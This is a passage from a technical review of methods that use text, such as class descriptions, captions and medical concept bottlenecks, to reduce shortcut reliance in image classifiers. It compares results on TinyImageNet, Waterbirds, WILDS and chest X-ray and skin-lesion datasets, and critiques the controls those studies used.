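Gowda and colleagues report that both methods made networks rely more on shape and less on texture in images where the two conflict, and made them more accurate on images with altered textures. They describe this as more human-like, but shape bias is only one aspect of human vision, and they did not compare the networks' errors with people's.

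They also trained networks on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested them on two shifted datasets:

| Training | TinyImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.7% | 10.6% | 1.9% |
| Explicit guidance | 65.6% | 15.0% | 2.9% |
| Implicit guidance | 60.0% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

Explicit guidance raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 4.4 points, but it also raised ordinary accuracy by 6.9 points. If the line relating the two accuracies had a slope of 1 on the logit scale, the ordinary gain alone would predict 13.7% on ImageNet-R, leaving an effective robustness of about 1.3 points. The true slope is unknown, because estimating it would take many models trained on TinyImageNet. The descriptions seem to have improved the network in general, with perhaps a small additional benefit under distribution shift.

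### When training with text is worth the cost

Neither kind of guidance added much training time on CelebA. Explicit guidance lengthened training from 576 to 591 seconds and added nothing to the finished network. Implicit guidance took about as long but added 3.3 million trainable parameters, and its language block has to stay in the finished classifier.

OpenAI's CLIP, which was pretrained on images with captions, correctly classified 70.1% of waterbirds on land without any training on the task, compared with 20.2% for Gowda and colleagues' best network. CLIP is larger and was trained on far more images, so the difference is weak evidence about the value of text. But a developer who can use CLIP has no reason to start from the weaker network.

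Training with text may be useful when the finished model has to be small or the developer can't use a pretrained one. *TextTeacher* (Nauen, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) tested which text helps in that case by training networks on ImageNet to predict both the class and a vector for some text about the image. A small vision transformer reached 77.5% accuracy without text, 77.4% when the text was just the class label, and 78.3% when it was a generated caption of each image. Only the captions helped, and only slightly. A class description gives more information than the label but, unlike a caption, is the same for every image in the class.

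*Borrowing Knowledge From Pre-trained Language Model* (2023) introduced a method that also uses text about classes. When Nauen and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, it lowered the small network's accuracy by 0.9 points and raised a larger one's by 2.5, so class-level text can help, but not reliably. Captions have their own risk, since a caption that mentions a lake could train the network to give the lake more weight. Nauen and colleagues measured accuracy and resistance to wrong labels, but not reliance on shortcuts.

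They also tested learning from a pretrained image model instead of captions. Training the larger network to imitate CLIP's image vectors took about 50% longer per pass through the data than training with captions, and reached 78.6% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for captions. Imitating the image-only DINOv2 took the same extra time and matched the captions' accuracy. Computing the image vectors in advance eliminated the extra time during training, and accuracy was 78.4% to 78.8%. Captions were therefore efficient, but an image-only teacher could provide much the same benefit.

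Adding text only during fine-tuning can lower accuracy. An appendix to *TextTeacher* describes a network pretrained on a larger set of labelled images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Text during pretraining raised final accuracy from 82.0% to 82.3%, but text only during fine-tuning lowered it to 77.6%. The test covered one small network and one strength of the text loss, but the drop is a good reason to compare fine-tuning with descriptions against fine-tuning alone.

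GALS has the best evidence of these methods against a known background shortcut, provided that CLIP can find the subject and the developer needs a separate classifier. LADS suits a developer who can deploy CLIP and name the missing setting. Explicit guidance is more useful for improving general accuracy when there are many related classes or few labelled images. For example, it raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.8% with a fifth of the CIFAR10 training images. With only two classes, a developer can skip the descriptions and tune the target similarity s directly.

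## Results on field data from WILDS and medicine

Waterbirds has a single, well-known shortcut. Wildlife cameras and hospital scanners can introduce many, including some that nobody has noticed. This makes methods that use text to name a shortcut harder to apply, and a gain on Waterbirds may not carry over to field data.

### What a class description can specify

For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. They included only such shifts that substantially lowered performance. They warn that robustness to constructed shifts may not transfer to real ones, and cite a method that improved performance on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

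Three of the datasets are image classification tasks that a class description could plausibly help with:

| Dataset | Task | What is new in the test | A description can specify | A description can't specify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 182 animal categories in 203,029 camera-trap photographs | Camera locations | Stripes, horns, body shape | Camera angle, lighting, the scenery at one site |
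| FMoW | 62 kinds of building and land use in 523,846 satellite images | Later years, with a different mix of regions | Runways, stadium seating, car parks | Haze, season, how a region's buildings happen to look |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or normal tissue in 455,954 microscope patches | A hospital | The shape and arrangement of cells | The exact shade of the stain, the scanner |

iWildCam contains a natural version of the Waterbirds problem. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, counted how many categories each camera had recorded. Half of the cameras had fewer than five, and none had more than 24. A model that recognizes the scenery at a site can therefore rule out most animals without looking at the one in the picture, but this doesn't work at a new site.

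The main score for iWildCam is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores of all categories, so rare animals count as much as common ones. The F1 score for zebras, for example, is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's "zebra" answers that are right and R is the share of zebras it finds. If 60% of the photographs showed one species and a model always named it, its accuracy would be 60% but its macro F1 would be 0.4%. The main score for FMoW is accuracy in the worst of five regions, a form of worst-group accuracy.

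### Fine-tuning CLIP with descriptions of shortcuts

Fine-tuning CLIP on a task can teach it new shortcuts. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this with text that describes shortcuts instead of classes. They used GPT-3.5 to list general features that might mislead an image classifier, such as background, texture and resolution, and then to write phrases for each one, such as "in the snow" or "on the beach".

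During training, StarFT adds a random phrase to each class name and checks how strongly each image matches the resulting captions. It penalizes the model if these matches move away from those of the original CLIP:

loss = contrastive loss + λ × average KL(original matches ‖ new matches).

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. StarFT leaves the captions for the image's own class out of this comparison. Suppose a photograph shows a zebra in a field, and the original CLIP assigns 70% to "an elephant in a field" and 30% to "a lion in the snow". If fine-tuning changed these to 90% and 10%, the penalty would be 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.15. The penalty can discourage fine-tuning from strengthening a shortcut, but it does not directly push the model to drop one that CLIP already had.

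The most direct comparison is with FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP with the same contrastive loss and captions such as "a photo of a zebra", but without the penalty. Standard fine-tuning trains on labels alone. CAR-FT, an earlier method, keeps CLIP's responses to general context prompts close to the original ones.

| Method | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, familiar | FMoW, new |
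|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| FLYP | 48.5 | 36.6 | 68.6 | 40.1 |
| CAR-FT | 45.8 | 37.0 | 68.4 | 40.7 |
| StarFT | 50.1 | 37.1 | 68.4 | 41.0 |

Kim and colleagues call all of these scores accuracies, but their iWildCam scores are similar to the macro F1 scores in other work, and their FMoW scores in new domains are similar to worst-region accuracies.

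StarFT beats FLYP by 0.5 points on new cameras and 0.9 points on new satellite images. It gains more on familiar cameras, 1.6 points, so the gap between familiar and new cameras is slightly wider. Changing one detail of the loss more than erased the gain on new cameras. When the researchers kept the captions for the image's own class in the penalty, the score there fell to 35.0, below standard fine-tuning.

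The meaning of the background phrases probably explains little of the FMoW result, because Kim and colleagues used the same phrases for every dataset. One of them, "surrounded by butterflies", is very unlikely to describe a satellite image of an airport.

A random-text control on ImageNet supports this reading. Average accuracy on four shifted test sets was 60.6% with FLYP. Adding the penalty raised it to 63.2% with plain class names, 63.8% with random words after the names, and 64.2% with the shortcut phrases. The penalty with random words therefore gave 3.2 of the 3.6 points gained with the shortcut phrases. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the model close to the original CLIP, with a small addition from naming the shortcuts. There was no such control for iWildCam or FMoW.

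StarFT looks much better on Waterbirds, a constructed test. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, without any Waterbirds images, its worst-group accuracy was 40.2%, compared with 21.5% for FLYP and 25.9% for unmodified CLIP. It beat FLYP by nearly 19 points there, but by less than one point on the field data. The training also differed, since the models for iWildCam and FMoW were trained on those datasets, but the contrast is a good reason not to choose a method by its Waterbirds score.

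### Turning descriptions of places into training images

In *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023) use text to change the training images. Their method, ALIA, resembles LADS but produces pictures, whereas LADS moves image vectors towards a setting named in text.

A captioning model first describes example images. GPT-4 then condenses the captions into a short list of settings that doesn't mention the classes. An image generator edits the training photographs to match, for example by placing an animal near a large body of water. One filter uses CLIP to discard obviously failed edits. Another discards edited images that a classifier trained on the originals still labels with high confidence, since the edit may have barely changed the image or turned the animal into something else.

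Using text this way makes sense for iWildCam because it could break the link between an animal and the places where cameras recorded it. But the text describes settings, so this doesn't test class descriptions. The text also can't easily capture differences between cameras, such as their height or how their flash lights an animal.

ALIA's published results are not a reliable basis for judging the method. Dunlap and colleagues report on the project's code page that they found a bug in how their code saved models and were rerunning the experiments, including those on iWildCam. In the new runs, ordinary image augmentation beat ALIA on bird species. On a dataset of aircraft, a ResNet-50 classifier did better with images generated from text alone than with ALIA's edited photographs.

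Comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning also need care because, according to *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024), ALIA writes its prompts from examples of the test distribution, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use. That paper introduces a rival method that also adjusts its prompts to the classifier's weaknesses, and reports that it outperforms ALIA with less generated data. A fair control for either method would edit the same number of images using prompts about unrelated places, like the disco and Supreme Court prompts used as a control for LADS.

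### How far tuning and text-free methods go

Differences of a point or less on these datasets mean little without a carefully tuned baseline. Irie and colleagues kept the standard FMoW network and changed only how they trained it. Reducing the batch size from 64 to 20 raised worst-region accuracy on the test set from 31.4% to 34.4%. A higher learning rate and more frequent checks for the best version of the model raised it to 34.8%, slightly above the 34.6% achieved by Fish, a method designed for distribution shift.

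Choosing a model is also difficult. On iWildCam, Irie and colleagues compared two saved versions of the network. The first was more accurate on the validation cameras (66.6% against 64.1%) but slightly less accurate on the test cameras (68.6% against 69.0%). The training, validation and test cameras all differ from one another, so a method may do best on validation by luck. These experiments used convolutional networks, and fine-tuned CLIP may be less sensitive to such settings. Still, the 3.4 points from tuning on FMoW are almost four times StarFT's lead over FLYP.

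*Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2024) provides a strong comparison without text. Its method, VDPG, keeps CLIP's image encoder fixed and doesn't use its text encoder. For each new camera or hospital, VDPG takes a small batch of unlabelled images, such as 16, and computes vectors that summarize what is distinctive about that source. It uses these vectors to adjust the features of every later image from that source. MABN also adapts to new sources with unlabelled images, but uses a convolutional network.

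| Method | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst region | FMoW, average | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional network | 31.0 | 32.3% | 53.0% | 70.3% |
| MABN | 38.3 | 36.6% | 53.2% | 92.4% |
| FLYP, large CLIP | 41.9 | 46.0% | 63.3% | not tested |
| VDPG, large CLIP | 46.5 | 46.4% | 61.9% | 96.0% |

VDPG beats FLYP by 4.6 points on iWildCam, though an ensembled version of FLYP reached 46.0. The two are about equal on FMoW. These scores aren't directly comparable with StarFT's, because Kim and colleagues used a smaller CLIP encoder and no images from the new cameras. Encoder size evidently matters a lot, since FLYP scored 36.6 on new cameras in Kim and colleagues' experiments and 41.9 in Chi and colleagues'.

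With the large encoder, an even simpler baseline, a linear classifier on CLIP's fixed image features, reached a macro F1 of 38.7 on new cameras, compared with 36.4 for fine-tuning the whole encoder. That 2.3-point difference is larger than StarFT's improvement over standard fine-tuning.

Chi and colleagues also ran a control similar to random text. When they replaced the vectors for each camera with zeros, macro F1 fell from 46.5 to 37.1, and with random vectors it fell to 24.5. The content of these vectors therefore matters, although some drop was likely anyway because the rest of the model had been trained with them. A few sample images can show a camera's angle or a hospital's stain much more exactly than a sentence can. When the shift consists of differences like these, images from the new site will probably help more than better descriptions.

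Chi and colleagues give no zero-shot result for Camelyon17 because, they say, its categories have no semantic meaning. That claim seems too strong, since a pathologist could describe both tumour and normal tissue in words. The harder problem is that the encoder may not have learned how the tissue those words describe looks under a microscope.

### A bottleneck built from medical texts

Medicine suits methods that use text because it has text about both classes and individual images. Textbooks and articles describe in detail what a disease looks like, and radiologists write a report on each X-ray.

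*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds in a concept bottleneck called KnoBo. GPT-4 uses passages retrieved from 5.5 million PubMed articles to write 150 concepts as questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy area in the lung). A smaller language model then answers each question for each image in a separate collection of 377,110 X-rays, based on the accompanying reports. These answers serve as labels for training one small classifier per concept. The skin lesion images had no reports, so the researchers used captions that GPT-4V wrote for 56,590 images.

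The loss for the linear layer that predicts the diagnosis includes a penalty

(1 / number of weights) × Σ |tanh(w) − w_prior|,

where w is a learned weight and w_prior is +1 or −1, according to whether a language model expects the concept to count for or against the diagnosis. This discourages the layer from using a concept in a medically implausible direction.

Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on ten datasets in which a second factor is correlated with the diagnosis. In one, the training images show only male patients in one class and only female patients in the other, and the test reverses this pairing. A classifier that recognized only sex would score 100% on images with the training pairing and 0% on the reversed ones, while random guessing would score 50% on both. In other datasets, the second factor is age, race, skin colour, body position or hospital. The researchers also tested KnoBo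 on ten ordinary datasets with random splits.

The baselines for KnoBo included a fine-tuned vision transformer, a linear probe, and LaBo, the earlier bottleneck model that uses CLIP to score phrases. Another baseline, language-shaped learning, fine-tunes the transformer on the same concept labels as KnoBo but predicts the diagnosis from its general image features, without a bottleneck. All the encoders had been trained on the same medical images.

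| Model | X-rays, familiar pairing | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, ordinary data | Skin, familiar pairing | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformer | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Linear probe | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% | 91.9% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| LaBo | 93.5% | 34.8% | 72.1% | 89.9% | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| Language-shaped learning | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
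| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

KnoBo's gains are far larger than StarFT's on iWildCam and FMoW. On reversed X-rays, KnoBo beats the fine-tuned transformer by 41.8 points and loses no accuracy on ordinary data, although the linear probe is slightly better there. On skin lesions, it gains 22.9 points but loses 6.2 on ordinary data. Yang and colleagues attribute that loss to having fewer images with text for learning the concepts.

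Language-shaped learning achieves 38.1 of the 41.8 points gained on X-rays without a bottleneck, which suggests that the labels taken from reports matter most. On skin lesions, it achieves half of the gain. The bottleneck helps accuracy on ordinary X-rays, where KnoBo is 6.1 points better.

LaBo's weak result supports the same conclusion. LaBo also uses medical phrases, but CLIP scores them without concept labels, and LaBo beats the linear probe by only 4 points on reversed X-rays. When Yang and colleagues replaced KnoBo's concept classifiers with CLIP's similarities, KnoBo's overall score, which averages the confounded and ordinary datasets, fell from 73.7% to 69.9% on X-rays and from 78.2% to 73.4% on skin lesions. Removing the penalty on the weights lowered the score by 2.0 points on X-rays and 0.1 on skin lesions.

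The explanation is probably the same as for the early bottlenecks trained on human labels. KnoBo learns what an opacity looks like from a large collection in which opacities don't indicate the patient's sex or hospital. It uses the small confounded dataset only to learn how to combine the concepts.

The medical literature contributed little. Averaged over familiar and reversed X-rays, concepts that GPT-4 wrote without documents scored 72.9%, concepts from PubMed 74.3% and concepts from textbooks 72.0%. On skin lesions, the scores were 78.4%, 78.3% and 77.5%. All of these concepts are medically sensible, so the comparison doesn't show how irrelevant ones would score. A random-concept control would test this by asking unrelated questions about the same reports and training the same number of concept classifiers on the answers.

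Some failures also don't show in the averages. On reversed X-rays, KnoBo scored 38.8% when the second factor was age and 45.3% when it was body position, both below the 50% expected from guessing. It therefore still relied on those factors, or on something closely related to them. Two medical students rated samples of the PubMed concepts for X-rays as highly relevant (3.7 out of 4) but less easy to verify in an image (2.8).

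### GPT-4 concepts for chest X-rays

In an earlier study, *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a simpler design without concept labels. They asked GPT-4 for short descriptors of each disease, such as "enlarged cardiac silhouette", and scored the descriptors with BioViL, a vision-language model trained on chest X-rays and reports. BioViL compares each descriptor with every region of the image, and the average similarity is the concept score.

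On four ordinary datasets, the concepts cost at most 0.4 points compared with a linear classifier on BioViL's image features, and on two of them they gained about 1.8 points. The researchers also built datasets whose pairing with sex or age reversed in the test, and repeated the experiment with general CLIP and with MedCLIP, another medical model:

| Encoder | Sex reversed: image features | Sex reversed: concepts | Age reversed: image features | Age reversed: concepts |
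|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21.3% | 35.8% | 4.0% | 15.0% |
| MedCLIP | 21.8% | 42.0% | 5.5% | 20.1% |
| BioViL | 71.6% | 79.6% | 9.4% | 50.7% |

Concepts helped with every encoder. But when sex was the shortcut, replacing CLIP with BioViL raised accuracy by 50 points without any concepts, and adding concepts raised it by another 8. When age was the shortcut, concepts raised accuracy from 9.4% to 50.7%, which is about chance for two classes. The classifier had largely stopped relying on age, but it still could not distinguish normal X-rays from abnormal ones.

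The result for age also depended on the source of the descriptions and on how the method combined image regions. Accuracy was 44.8% with descriptions by radiologists and 38.5% with concepts that GPT-4 extracted from real reports. With GPT-4's original concepts, replacing the average over image regions with a learned linear layer lowered accuracy to 27.0%. Using a convolution instead raised it to 57.5% but made the classifier much worse when sex was the shortcut.

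Part of the benefit may come from giving the classifier less information. In one test it received 28 concept scores, whereas BioViL's image vector has 128 numbers. Fewer numbers give it less opportunity to pick up age, whatever the concepts mean. Yan and colleagues tested irrelevant concepts only on an ordinary dataset with six diseases. Accuracy was 63.3% with the real concepts, 53.0% when GPT-4 was asked for irrelevant radiology descriptors, and 56.0% when it was asked for random visual features of a photograph. The content of the concepts therefore matters for ordinary accuracy. Repeating this control on the reversed datasets would show whether the content also affects reliance on the shortcut.

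In *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024) also guide a bottleneck with clinical knowledge. They tested this approach on two medical image datasets and found an improvement, especially on images from outside the training domain.

### Finding a shortcut with words

Text can also help to inspect a classifier trained only on images. In *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023) did this for two tasks, separating benign from malignant masses in mammograms (breast X-rays) and doing the same for skin lesions in photographs.

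They first fitted a linear classifier with weights β to CLIP's image vectors. They then approximated those weights by a sum of word vectors,

β ≈ c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … ,

using 14 general adjectives such as "round", "coarse" and "asymmetric". A positive coefficient c means that the word points towards "malignant". Many of the results made medical sense. For example, "round" pointed towards benign masses and "asymmetric" towards malignant ones.

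To look for shortcuts, the researchers added a word for something they already suspected. Doctors leave small metal clips in the breast after a biopsy and often mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, so the words were "clip" and "marker". They also checked the images that matched each word best:

| Word | Coefficient | Malignant among the top 10% of matches | Malignant among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
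| "clip" (mammograms) | 0.06 | 57% | 50% |
| "marker" (skin) | 0.11 | 45% | 32% |

The evidence for ink is fairly good, since a difference of 13 points is around three standard errors with about 147 images in the top group. The 7-point difference for clips is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The word "marker" also matched pictures with a ruler beside the lesion, so the shortcut may be broader than ink.

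The coefficients are weaker evidence than the counts. The cosine similarity between the original 14-word approximation and the real classifier was 0.11 for mammograms and 0.10 for skin lesions, so the words accounted for about 1% of the squared length of β. Fourteen random directions in a 512-dimensional space would account for nearly 3% on average. The words may still reflect something real, but they leave out most of what the classifier uses.

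Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the words were useful to people. Twelve people without medical training classified 50 skin lesions with an average accuracy of 52.2%. After reading the top three words for each class, they reached 62.0% on the same pictures. The words did not clearly improve accuracy on mammograms. A comparison group given random adjectives would show how much of the gain on skin lesions came from the words rather than from seeing the pictures again.

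None of this changed the classifiers. The method found ink because someone thought to check for it, and it doesn't show how much an ink mark alters any particular prediction. To find out, a developer would have to erase the marks digitally and measure the change in the scores. The developer would then have to remove the shortcut, for example by retraining on the edited images, and test the new model on lesions from a clinic that doesn't mark them.
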